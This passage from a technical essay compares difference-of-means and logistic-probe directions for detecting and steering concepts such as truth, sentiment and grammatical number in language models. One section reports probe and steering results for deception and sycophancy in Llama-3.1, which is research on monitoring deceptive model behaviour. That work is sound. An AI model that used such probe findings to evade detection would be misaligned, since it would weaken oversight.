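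The push can also produce activations unlike any in the data. In the sentence-length example, length varied so little within the template that the Fisher direction was (1, 5), with truth on the first axis and length on the second. Adding Δ to the average false activation gives the average true one. A step of the same length along the Fisher direction raises truth by 0.8 units instead of 4, and changes sentence length by 4 units, or 12 within-class standard deviations. Such an activation may still be ordinary for other kinds of text. If it isn't, the change may have no effect on later layers, or effects unrelated to truth.

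One precaution is to make the step proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. Li and colleagues (2023) did this in a steering method called inference-time intervention, and Yao and colleagues show that the push then stays consistent when all the activations are rescaled together. In the sentence-length example, the step along the Fisher direction would be about three and a half times shorter than the step along the difference of means. This would keep the activation closer to the data but would hardly change its truth component.

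Estimation error also weakens the push. For sentiment in Gemma 4 E2B, the cosines are 0.72 for the difference of means and 0.18 for the logistic weights. If these cosines reflect a shared part and a random part, each direction's cosine with the shared part is the square root of the measured one, 0.85 or 0.42. In thousands of dimensions, the random part is nearly perpendicular to almost anything the later layers respond to, so a push of fixed length would lose about 15% of its effect with the difference of means and 58% with the logistic weights.

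### Belrose's worst-case argument

In a post on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose argues for the difference of means. Her argument assumes that the model's own version of the concept corresponds to a linear readout, r·x + b. The weights r are unknown, and the argument does not require them. The researcher has activations and labels, but the labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the model's. For example, truth labels could contain common human misconceptions.

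The only other assumption is that the readout predicts the labels better than any constant prediction. Belrose calls such a readout admissible. With logistic loss and equal numbers of true and false statements, the best constant prediction is a probability of 0.5, which has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so any readout with a lower expected loss is admissible. The loss function must be convex, and a higher score must never increase the loss on a true statement or reduce it on a false one. Logistic loss and hinge loss, which support vector machines use, both meet these conditions.

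Theorem 1, the result that Mallen and colleagues cited, states that r·Δ is positive for every admissible readout. The proof supposes that r·Δ is zero or negative, so that true statements have an average score no higher than that of false ones, and derives a contradiction:

1. Replace each statement's score with the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality).
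2. Replace both class averages with the overall average, which lies between them. The scores of true statements rise or stay the same, and those of false statements fall or stay the same, so again the loss cannot rise.
3. All statements now have the same score. The readout has become a constant, and its loss is at least that of the best constant.

The original loss was at least as high, so the readout was not admissible.

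Theorem 2 is the converse. If r·Δ is positive, the readout becomes admissible after multiplying r by some positive number and choosing a suitable intercept. For logistic loss, suppose we add c(r·x) to the best constant, where c is small and positive. The loss initially changes at a rate of −ȳ(1 − ȳ)(r·Δ) per unit of c, where ȳ is the share of true statements. This rate is negative, so a small enough c gives a lower loss than the constant alone.

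Theorem 2 needs the extra condition that the loss is differentiable, because its proof takes a derivative at the best constant. Belrose's wording also covers hinge loss, which may not have a derivative there. With hinge loss, if one label is much more common and the classes overlap, the best classifier can be a constant even though the class means differ. For logistic loss, the two theorems together show that rescaling can make a readout admissible exactly when the angle between its weights and Δ is less than 90 degrees.

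A push of length 1 along u changes the readout's score by r·u. In Theorem 3, Belrose shows that the direction of Δ gives the best worst-case change over all admissible readouts. For any other u, some r is less than 90 degrees from Δ but more than 90 degrees from u. By Theorem 2, a rescaled version of this r is admissible, and the push lowers its score. The published proof lets the weights in r grow without limit, which would usually make the readout worse than a constant, but the result needs only one admissible readout whose score falls.

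In the city-size example, Δ lies along the truth axis and the probe lies 33 degrees below it. A readout 70 degrees above the axis is admissible after rescaling. This readout is 103 degrees from the probe, which is more than a right angle, so steering a statement toward "true" along the probe would shift the readout toward "false".

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect. Because r can be almost perpendicular to Δ, the effect of a push along Δ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and no direction can guarantee an effect above some fixed positive size. The theorem therefore does not show that the difference of means is the most effective direction for any particular model.

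### When the model reads the concept accurately

If r is known, pushing along r itself has the strongest effect per unit length, as EleutherAI acknowledges. If a model's later layers read truth as the best linear classifier does, r would be proportional to S⁻¹Δ, and the probe would steer the model best. Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between the difference of means and their best-detecting directions. If r lay along one of those detecting directions, a push along the difference of means would have only 25% to 46% of the effect of an equally long push along r. If r were proportional to Δ instead, a push along the detecting direction would be the weaker one, by the same percentages.

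Theorem 3 favours the difference of means partly because it allows very inaccurate readouts, such as the one at 70 degrees, which has an AUROC of only 0.62. The table shows the effects in the city-size example when we require a minimum AUROC. Each effect is for the worst readout that meets the requirement, and the largest possible effect is 1. Negative angles lie below the truth axis.

| AUROC of the readout | Angles of the readouts | Worst effect, difference of means | Worst effect, probe | Push with the best worst case |
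|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | −90° to 90° | 0 | −0.54 | 0° |
| at least 0.7 | −69° to 54° | 0.35 | 0.06 | −8° |
| at least 0.9 | −53° to 4° | 0.60 | 0.80 | −25° |
| at least 0.95 | −48° to −10° | 0.67 | 0.92 | −29° |

When readouts must reach an AUROC of at least 0.9, the probe already has the better worst case. As the requirement approaches 0.99, the highest AUROC possible here, only readouts close to the probe meet it. The same happens in any number of dimensions, because S⁻¹Δ is the most accurate linear readout for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

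There is some reason to expect later layers of a trained model to read truth accurately, since training rewards good predictions and discounting city size would improve them. But those layers would need to discount the variation in all the text the model handles, whereas a probe discounts only the variation in its own training set. The table also leaves out effects on anything other than truth. Pushing along the probe direction lowers the represented city size too, however the model reads truth.

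Sadeghi and Becker tested the opposite assumption, that a model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δ. In all six combinations of model and concept, a formula based on this assumption correctly predicted which range of directions would steer best. But it underestimated the effects for sentiment in Llama and Qwen and for both concepts in Gemma, so the part of the push perpendicular to Δ also mattered in those cases.

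### When the readout is not linear

The layers after the push contain attention and nonlinear feed-forward blocks, so no single r describes their response exactly. For a very small push, the response is approximately linear, with the gradient of the output in place of r. But the gradient changes from one activation to another and need not be an admissible predictor of the labels, so Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the gradient's inner product with Δ is positive. A push large enough to change the model's answer may also be too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

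Fabien Roger reported early signs of this problem in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. He used pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". In one sentence's activations, he replaced the part along a candidate gender direction with the corresponding part from the other sentence. If the direction carried the gender information the model uses, the probability of "pink" should have moved to its value for the other sentence.

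Classifier directions did almost as badly on this test as the simple difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". Roger suggests that classifiers may have struggled to find the right direction because the activations formed several clusters. He links this to the view that a network acts linearly only within each cluster, in which case the best steering direction would vary between clusters. The evidence is limited, since he used five sentence patterns for training and eleven for testing, and classifiers did better in a smaller GPT-2 model.

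### When a nuisance feature differs between the classes

Belrose's guarantee also covers correlated concepts that a researcher may not want to change. Among affirmative city statements, the probable ones tend to be true, so a readout that measures only statement probability predicts the truth labels better than a constant. This makes the readout admissible, so Theorem 1 guarantees that steering towards "true" with the difference of means also moves the readout towards "probable".

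The probe may steer better than the difference of means or much worse. In the statement-probability example, steering along the difference of means raises probability by 3 units for every 4 units of truth. If probability has ten times the within-class variance of truth, steering along the probe raises probability by only 0.3 units for the same 4 units of truth, so the probe is both the better detector and the cleaner steering direction. If truth instead has ten times the variance of probability, steering along the probe raises probability by 30 units for every 4 units of truth.

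Fel and colleagues state that the difference of means is the displacement that the concept itself produces, provided that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the means. Balanced or carefully paired examples can meet this condition.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to derive the relation between scoring and displacement from the model itself. They studied its last step, where the scoring weights are known. The model has an output vector γ(y) for each word y, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

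λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for other such pairs, like "woman" and "man", point the same way, their common direction, g, is the set of weights the model uses to read gender. A trained probe can differ from g because the probe uses correlations in its training data. For example, if most of the French text were about men, a gender probe could include a component for language, but g would not.

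A steering vector for gender should raise the gender score without changing the score of any concept that can vary freely alongside it, such as English or French. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. If h is the set of weights for language, the steering vector s must satisfy

s·g > 0 and s·h = 0

Suppose a model computes a gender score with weights g = (1, 0) and a language score with weights h = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to the activations raises the gender score by 1 but also raises the language score by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the gender score by 0.8 and leaves the language score unchanged. So even the exact weights a model uses to compute a concept's score can be a poor steering vector if they are not perpendicular to the weights for other concepts.

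Training does not determine which concepts are perpendicular in the Euclidean sense, because multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, gᵀMh, that is zero for all pairs of causally separable concepts. They prove that Mg is then the steering vector for gender, provided that g and the weights of enough concepts separable from gender form a basis of the whole space. In the example, a suitable M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Then gᵀMh is zero, and Mg is (1, −0.75), which is parallel to (0.8, −0.6).

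They estimate M as the inverse covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary, assuming that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across randomly drawn words. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, is little help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This matrix turns weights into a displacement. The Fisher discriminant also uses an inverse covariance, but computes it from activations and uses it to turn a displacement into weights.

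The theory supports the difference of means when the examples are perfectly matched. The final activations for "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should differ only in gender, so their difference is a steering vector of the required kind. Park and colleagues note that prompt pairs that meet their definition exactly are hard to find, so they construct steering vectors from the output words instead.

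The construction covers only some cases of steering. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also restates the definitions in terms of the last layer's output at the last token. People usually steer in earlier layers, where the model's reading weights are unknown, and the output vectors can't replace them. In Roger's tests, the direction from "he" to "she" worked on simple gender sentences at the last layer of GPT-J but failed in the middle layers.

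Golechha and colleagues add in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the method requires concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, so it is unclear how to apply it to truthfulness or sycophancy. They also object to the evidence for the inner product. After the inverse-covariance correction, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Random groups of words and the output vectors of an untrained model showed the same pattern. Near-perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that M captures the structure of meaning. The objection does not affect the requirement that a steering vector be perpendicular to the weights of the concepts it should leave alone.

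The Euclidean inner product may also be less arbitrary than the algebra implies. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under it. The model's own reading weights would then be close to a good steering vector, at least at the last layer. This would not follow for logistic-regression weights, because they also depend on how the probe's training examples vary.

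### What the model's readout would have to be like

For a push of fixed length, the difference of means has a larger effect on the concept than the probe does when r makes a smaller angle with Δ than with the probe's weights w:

r·(Δ/‖Δ‖ − w/‖w‖) > 0

The difference of means would have the larger steering effect in a model whose later layers respond most to the displacement that the concept normally produces and correct little for nuisance features. It could also have the larger effect if those layers correct for different features from those in the probe's training data. Logistic regression has the larger effect if the later layers discount roughly the same features as the probe, in roughly the same proportions.

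Steering along the logistic regression probe has no side effects if later layers don't use the nuisance features that the probe subtracts. The difference of means includes any other feature whose average differs between the classes, so steering along it has no side effects if the data balance those features or later layers don't use them.

The estimator with the larger effect may also have more side effects. For example, a model could discount city size when it judges truth but still use it to answer questions about population. Steering with the probe would then change the model's judgements of truth most strongly, but would also change its answers about population. Activations and labels alone are not enough to determine whether a model works this way, because they contain no information about r. That requires changing the activations and measuring how the model responds.

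## Experiments that steer with both directions

In most experiments that push a model along both directions, the difference of means changes the model's answers more than the weights of a logistic-regression probe do. The gap is large in LLaMA-2-13B but much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B, and it may come partly from a scaling rule that makes the push along the logistic direction shorter. The main exception is *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammar tasks on which the probe beat the difference of means at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found an error in the benchmark's code. When they corrected it and reran the affected tasks on models of up to 410 million parameters, the two directions performed almost equally well.

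### Truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2 with truth directions from several datasets and tested all of them on statements about Spanish words. Each prompt began with two examples, a statement that "fruta" means "goat", marked FALSE, and one that "carne" means "meat", marked TRUE. A new statement followed, which the model had to label as TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They did this only over the end of the statement, in the layers where replacing activations had shifted the model's verdict in their earlier test.

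Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the model's probabilities for the two verdicts. The normalised indirect effect of pushing false statements towards true is

(D for pushed false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

The score is 0 if the push does nothing, and 1 if it raises D for false statements to the value D has for unpushed true ones. If D were −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a push that raised D for the false statements to 0 would score 0.5. For pushes from true to false, true and false statements swap places in the formula.

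| Training data | Push | 13B: logistic | 13B: difference of means | 70B: logistic | 70B: difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| | true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | false to true | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| | true to false | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | false to true | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
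| | true to false | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | false to true | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| | true to false | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | false to true | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| | true to false | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means has the larger effect in every row, often by a factor of three or more. The probes trained on true and false statements all classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so comparing their accuracy did not reveal this gap.

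In the 70B model, the logistic direction scores higher in three of the ten rows, all of them pushes from true to false. Several of these scores are close to 1, where differences between pushes barely show because the measure uses probabilities, which stop changing once the model is confident of the opposite verdict. Scores for pushes from false to true were further from 1, and the difference of means scored higher in every one of those rows.

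### The length of the push

A comparison of two steering directions also has to fix how far to move along each one. Marks and Tegmark chose the length so that, on the probe's own score, the push turns the average false statement into the average true one. With logistic weights w, the push that does this is

(w·Δ / ‖w‖²) w

which is the projection of Δ onto w. For the difference of means, w is Δ, so the push is the whole of Δ. The logistic push has length ‖Δ‖ cos α, where α is the angle between the two directions, so it is shorter unless they coincide. Only part of the shorter push points along Δ, and the movement along Δ shrinks by cos² α.

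| Angle between the directions | Length of the logistic push, relative to Δ | Its movement along Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 0.07 |

A rough calculation shows how much the shorter logistic push could matter. Suppose the 13B model responded only to movement along Δ, and in proportion to it. The city directions' scores of 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for difference of means would then imply an angle of 66 degrees between them, which is within the range that Sadeghi and Becker measured in other models. A logistic push as long as Δ would have scored 0.32 instead of 0.13. On these assumptions, the shorter push accounts for about 0.19 of the 0.64 gap, and the difference in direction accounts for the rest.

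The logistic direction can still have the larger effect under this rule. Let r be the weights with which later layers read truth. If r is 60 degrees from Δ and w lies halfway between them, the logistic push has 1.5 times the effect of Δ, despite being 13% shorter. If w is parallel to r, the two pushes tie, because the rule makes them change the score along w equally. With pushes of equal length, the logistic direction would have twice the effect in this case. If w is farther from Δ than r is, on the same side, the difference of means has the larger effect.

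The same rule may explain a result in the table that surprised Marks and Tegmark. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish statements better than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but they steered the 13B model much worse (0.26 against 0.71 for the difference of means, from false to true). Marks and Tegmark had also found that in the 13B model, the two sets separate true from false statements in opposite directions, so pooling them cancels much of Δ and shortens the steering vector. In the 70B model the two sets separate in the same direction, and pooling hardly changed the effect.

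Using pushes of equal length would not make the comparison fair either, because a longer push may do no more damage to the text if it is along a direction in which the model's activations vary more. A more informative experiment would try many strengths of each push and compare the largest effects at the same loss of text quality.

### Why likely text gave a good steering direction

The last two rows of the table come from Marks and Tegmark's control text, which has no truth value and ends in either a very likely or an unlikely word. The difference of means from this text still steered false statements towards TRUE with a score of 0.70 in the 13B model, about as well as the direction from "larger than" statements.

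Marks and Tegmark suggest that the choice of test statements explains the result. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so if the model relies partly on probability to judge them, pushing it towards "probable" also pushes it towards TRUE. Marks and Tegmark still list the result as an open question, because probes trained on this text are poor at classifying true and false statements in general.

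The length of the steering vector is another possible cause. The rule sets this length based on the gap between the two classes in the training data, which could be very wide when one class uses the most likely word and the other uses the hundredth most likely. A long vector can have a large effect even if only a small part of it points towards truth. Marks and Tegmark don't report the lengths, so the table isn't enough to distinguish this explanation from theirs.

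Negated statements would better test whether a direction represents truth or probability. For sentences such as "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'goat'", the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, so a probability direction should push the model towards FALSE where a truth direction pushes it towards TRUE. The steering experiment tested only affirmative statements, so a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. The evidence is stronger for the direction from cities and their negations, because its training data largely balanced probability and it steered better than the direction from cities alone in both models.

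### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio used this same scaling rule and the normalised indirect effect to study their three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, shifted the activations across the transcript, and asked whether the behaviour was present, using YES and NO instead of TRUE and FALSE. They steered five neighbouring layers at once, each with its own direction, and tested shifts up to twice the standard length.

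They averaged over all the tokens of a passage to compute the difference of means and the ordinary logistic direction. A third direction came from a logistic probe that learns which tokens to give more weight, known as attention pooling. The effects of a push of standard length were:

| Behaviour | Test data | Difference of means | Logistic | Logistic, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | same as training | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
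| | AI Liar | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| | Roleplaying | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| High stakes | same as training | 1.54 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| | real conversations | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | same as training | −0.53 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| | arithmetic | −0.92 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

For deception and high stakes, the difference of means steers better than logistic regression on every test set except AI Liar, where hardly any steering works. The ordinary logistic direction detected deception on AI Liar with an AUROC of 0.97, but steering with it moved the model's verdict slightly in the wrong direction, and doubling the steering strength moved it further that way (−0.09).

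A push of standard length along the difference of means moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. Bajwa and Poesio say this of standard pushes in general, but a logistic push only gives the activation the same score on the logistic probe as the average with the behaviour. The logistic push is also shorter, as in LLaMA-2, though doubling its length partly makes up for this. On real conversations, a double logistic push had an effect of 0.32, less than half the 0.72 of a standard push along the difference of means. For Roleplaying, the figures were 0.04 and 0.13. The shorter length of the logistic push can explain these gaps only if the two directions are more than 60 degrees apart. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layers by the effect of the difference of means, so some of its lead may come from that choice.

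The order changes for sycophancy, where the attention-pooled direction has the largest effect. Bajwa and Poesio suggest this is probably because a sycophantic reply and a candid one share a template and differ mainly in the last word. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes that difference, whereas attention pooling can concentrate on the last word. The ordinary logistic direction used the same averaging as the difference of means and had almost no effect when steering either way, so the sycophancy result is better evidence for choosing tokens carefully than for using logistic regression.

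They also let the model write its own replies under steering and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. Each score is an average over 24 replies. On prompts like the high-stakes training data, steering at double strength along the difference of means raised the behaviour rating from 4.1 to 7.5, while both logistic directions raised it to about 5.3. On real conversations, no direction changed the rating much, although the model's verdicts had changed considerably.

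Which estimator steers sycophancy better depends on whether one measures the model's verdicts on transcripts or its own writing. A standard push along the difference of means raised the sycophancy rating for arithmetic from 1.0 to 9.4, although the same push had made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. It also lowered coherence from 8.2 to 4.2, and a double push dropped both ratings to 1.0, so steering this way worked only in a narrow range of strengths. Neither logistic direction raised the sycophancy rating noticeably at any positive strength.

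### Attention heads and reflections

The difference of means also did better in an earlier comparison. In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the output of each attention head and used the probes' accuracy to choose which heads to steer. They then tried to make the model more truthful by steering along the logistic weights, the difference of means or a direction from an unsupervised method. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the difference of means was clearly the best of the three. Li and colleagues' rule for the step size, described in the previous section, usually makes the step along the logistic direction shorter as well.

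Mallen and colleagues used neither a fixed push nor a chosen strength. They reflected each activation in a plane through the average activation, at right angles to the direction being tested:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

Here h is the activation, μ is the average over the probe's training data, and w is the direction, scaled to length 1. Each activation's score moves to the opposite side of the average by the same amount, so an activation that scores 3 above ends up 3 below. Its distance from the average activation stays the same, which limits how unusual the new activation can be.

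Mallen and colleagues applied the reflection to the models they had finetuned to make systematic errors for Bob, with 300 examples per test, and measured whether the answers still matched Bob's labels. Reflections along the difference of means disturbed the answers much more than reflections along the logistic or Fisher direction. In early layers the results were erratic, and any of the directions could reduce the match to chance, probably because the activations no longer resembled anything the model normally produces. In the middle layers, where the difference of means transferred best as a detector, even its effect on the answers was fairly small. The paper shows these effects in a graph and gives no figures for how much larger the effect of the difference of means was.

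With equal numbers of true and false statements, the reflection has the same average size as the push in the LLaMA-2 experiment. The average false statement lies at μ − Δ/2, so the reflection moves it by (w·Δ)w, which is again the projection of Δ onto the direction. The logistic direction is therefore at the same disadvantage in both experiments, because it moves statements a shorter distance than the difference of means does.

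### Interchange interventions on grammar tasks

Arora and colleagues tested whether a direction carries grammatical information that the Pythia models (14 million to 6.9 billion parameters) use to predict the next word. A typical task pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Other tasks involve pronouns, questions and misleading sentence openings. Each of the 29 tasks has 400 training examples and 100 test examples.

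An interchange intervention copies information from one sentence to the other. Let b be an activation from the base sentence, the one the model is processing, and s the matching activation from the source sentence. For a direction a of length 1, the intervention replaces b with

b + ((s − b)·a)a

The new activation has the source sentence's score along direction a and is unchanged in every perpendicular direction. If a encodes grammatical number, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "are". The experimenter doesn't have to choose a steering strength, because the two sentences determine how far the activation moves.

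The measure is the change in the log odds of the source sentence's next word against the base sentence's. Arora and colleagues took the best position in the sentence at each layer, then averaged over layers and tasks. Higher scores mean a larger effect:

| Pythia model | Logistic probe | Difference of means | Fisher discriminant | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
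| 160M | 3.13 | 2.23 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 410M | 3.69 | 3.22 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 1B | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 6.9B | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The probe also scored highest in the four model sizes not shown here. In the largest model, its score corresponds to multiplying the odds of the other word by about 31, compared with 18 for the difference of means and 1.3 for the Fisher discriminant.

They also tested distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to make the model produce the other word. It scored 9.95 in the largest model, far above both estimators. A method with access to the model's output may simply learn to force any answer it is trained to produce, so they added a control task that replaced "he" and "she" with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". They defined selectivity as a method's score on the real task minus its score on the control. In the largest model, selectivity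 was 3.79 for the probe, 2.85 for the difference of means and 2.48 for distributed alignment search. The control removed the advantage of distributed alignment search but left the order of the two estimators unchanged.

The average interchange is the same size as the pushes in LLaMA-2. If the base sentences belong to one class and the source sentences to the other, the average of s − b is Δ, so the average movement is the projection of Δ onto the direction. A difference in average push length therefore cannot explain why the probe did better than difference of means here and worse in LLaMA-2.

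### Tuning the penalty

Unlike the other experiments, CausalGym tuned the logistic penalty for its effect on the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues did this on the three smallest models, using a separate sample of sentences. In their notation λ is the strength of the L2 penalty:

| Pythia model | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
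| 14M | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 31M | 1.77 | 2.03 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 70M | 1.72 | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.12 |

The last column comes from the test sentences, so small differences from the other columns mean little. Without a penalty, the probe scores lower than the difference of means in all three models. As the penalty increases, the probe's score rises to a peak and then falls. In the 14M model, the probe with the strongest penalty scores nearly the same as the difference of means, which is expected because a strong penalty turns the logistic direction towards Δ.

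Arora and colleagues leave open why a penalty makes a probe more effective, but part of the reason may be geometric. Suppose a model reads grammatical number along a direction r at some angle to Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes and a readout direction that all examples share, interchanges along Δ and along r have equal effects. Any direction strictly between them has a larger effect, and the maximum is exactly halfway. As the penalty grows, the probe turns towards Δ, so it may pass between r and Δ on the way. If r were the Fisher direction in the city-size example, 33 degrees from Δ, the halfway direction would have about 10% more effect than either. A stronger penalty also reduces noise in the weights, which would help even if r were parallel to Δ.

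For the larger models, Arora and colleagues extrapolated from these results to choose two penalties to try on each model, and reported the better one. In the 6.9B model, logistic regression's median score across tasks was 0.85 times the effect of copying the whole activation with one penalty and 0.65 times with the other. The difference of means scored 0.71, so the choice of penalty determined which method ranked higher.

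Noise in a direction weakens an interchange more than a push of fixed length, because it also reduces how much of the source sentence's information gets copied. The interchange's effect is multiplied by the square of the cosine between the direction and its noise-free version. For the sentiment directions from Gemma 4 E2B, that would mean a loss of 28% with the difference of means and 82% with the logistic weights.

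The Fisher discriminant may have done hardly better than a random direction because it has no penalty and favours axes along which the training examples barely vary. There are probably many such axes, even in the 14M model, whose activations have only 128 entries, because the sentences come from templates with few options at each position. The poor result is evidence against an unregularised covariance correction estimated from a few hundred templated sentences, but it is only weak evidence about a correction with enough data or a well-chosen penalty λ.

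### What the corrected code changes

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. The swap is harmless when the two sentences have the same number of tokens up to that position, as they always do in ten of the 29 tasks. In the other 19, the code reads the wrong token in 12% to 100% of the training pairs. For example, it might record the activation over "taxi" instead of "driver", or read the padding after the end of a sentence.

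The published scores suggest that this error produced the probe's lead. In the 31M model, the probe and the difference of means both average 1.8 on the ten tasks the error didn't affect. On the 19 affected tasks, the probe averages 2.4 and the difference of means still averages 1.8. However, the ten unaffected tasks cover only two grammatical kinds, so the kind of task could also explain why the probe leads only on the affected tasks.

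Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the 19 tasks on the five models with up to 410 million parameters, this time with the positions in the right order. They compared each method with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a position with the one from the source sentence. The median effect of the difference of means, relative to whole-state patching, rose from 0.58 to 0.78, depending on the model, to between 0.96 and 0.98. The probes reached 0.96 to 1.00. Both directions now had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation, so neither could outperform the other by much.

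The error probably hurt the difference of means more because it mixed activations from different words in the training data. The average of each class then depends partly on which wrong words the code read, and the difference of means includes any resulting contrast. A logistic probe can give less weight to features that distinguish "taxi" from "driver" if those features don't reliably predict the label. In the task on "he" and "she", for example, the names at the start of the sentence can differ in their number of tokens. The 31M model's published scores on that task were 1.74 for the probe and 0.52 for the difference of means, the widest relative gap among the tasks where either had a sizeable effect.

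The error does not explain why the Fisher discriminant failed, since its published average in the 31M model was only 0.05 on the ten unaffected tasks. Distributed alignment search also remained far ahead after the correction, at 1.9 to 3.7 times the effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that such an excess comes from the method's training objective, because the network itself produces no more than the effect of the whole activation at that position. A direction can exceed that effect only if the rest of the activation would have pushed the answer the other way. A large interchange effect therefore does not by itself show that a direction isolates a concept well.

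### Sorting the results

The type of intervention explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. The pushes in LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1, Mallen and colleagues' reflections and CausalGym's interchanges all move the average activation by the projection of Δ onto the direction. A push moves every example by the same amount, while the movement in a reflection depends on the example's own score and in an interchange on a matched sentence. All three move activations less on average along the logistic direction than along the difference of means, so they underestimate the logistic direction's effect per unit of length. None of these comparisons used pushes of equal length for the two directions.

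The penalty and the code error account for most of CausalGym's contrary result. In the small models, an unpenalised probe did worse than the difference of means, a probe with a tuned penalty did better, and with corrected code the two performed almost equally. Mallen and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 0.001, and Bajwa and Poesio used a fixed λ of 10 on standardised activations. Neither study tuned the penalty for steering, so their logistic directions may steer less effectively than tuned ones would. The two unfiltered directions that Zhao and colleagues steered with had much more similar effects.

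Differences between the training and test data could explain some of the remaining gap. CausalGym fits and tests each direction on sentences from the same templates, while the truth directions in LLaMA-2 were fitted on statements about cities or numbers and tested on statements about Spanish words. But for deception and high stakes in Llama-3.1, the ordinary logistic direction was also weaker on data like its own training set, so the gap can appear without a change of context. The near tie in the corrected code also covers only models of up to 410 million parameters and grammatical features that a single word determines. The wide gap in LLaMA-2-13B, where the concept was broader and no tuning of the penalty for steering was reported, is still unexplained.

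## Where between the two directions detection and steering work best

Detection and steering work best at different points between the covariance-corrected direction and the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker tried 14 directions along this range in three language models, steering at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In all six of their main tests, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection. But the best steering direction was often an intermediate one, and its advantage over the difference of means depended on the concept, the layer and the texts.

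### The design

Earlier experiments compared two fixed directions, whereas Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions from the shrinkage family w(λ), which moves towards the difference of means as λ grows. They used 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the last, and added the difference of means as an end point. As before, τ is the average within-class variance per entry, and the covariance and the identity matrix get equal weight at λ = τ.

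Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, each at a layer a little under halfway through the network. For truthfulness, they used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, with 5,882 answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the directions from half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the other half, reading the activation at the last token in both cases.

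The researchers steered the model by adding the direction at the last token of the prompt and at every token after it. For truthfulness, they measured how much this changed the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and they measured the change in the log odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

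### Comparing directions at the same side effect

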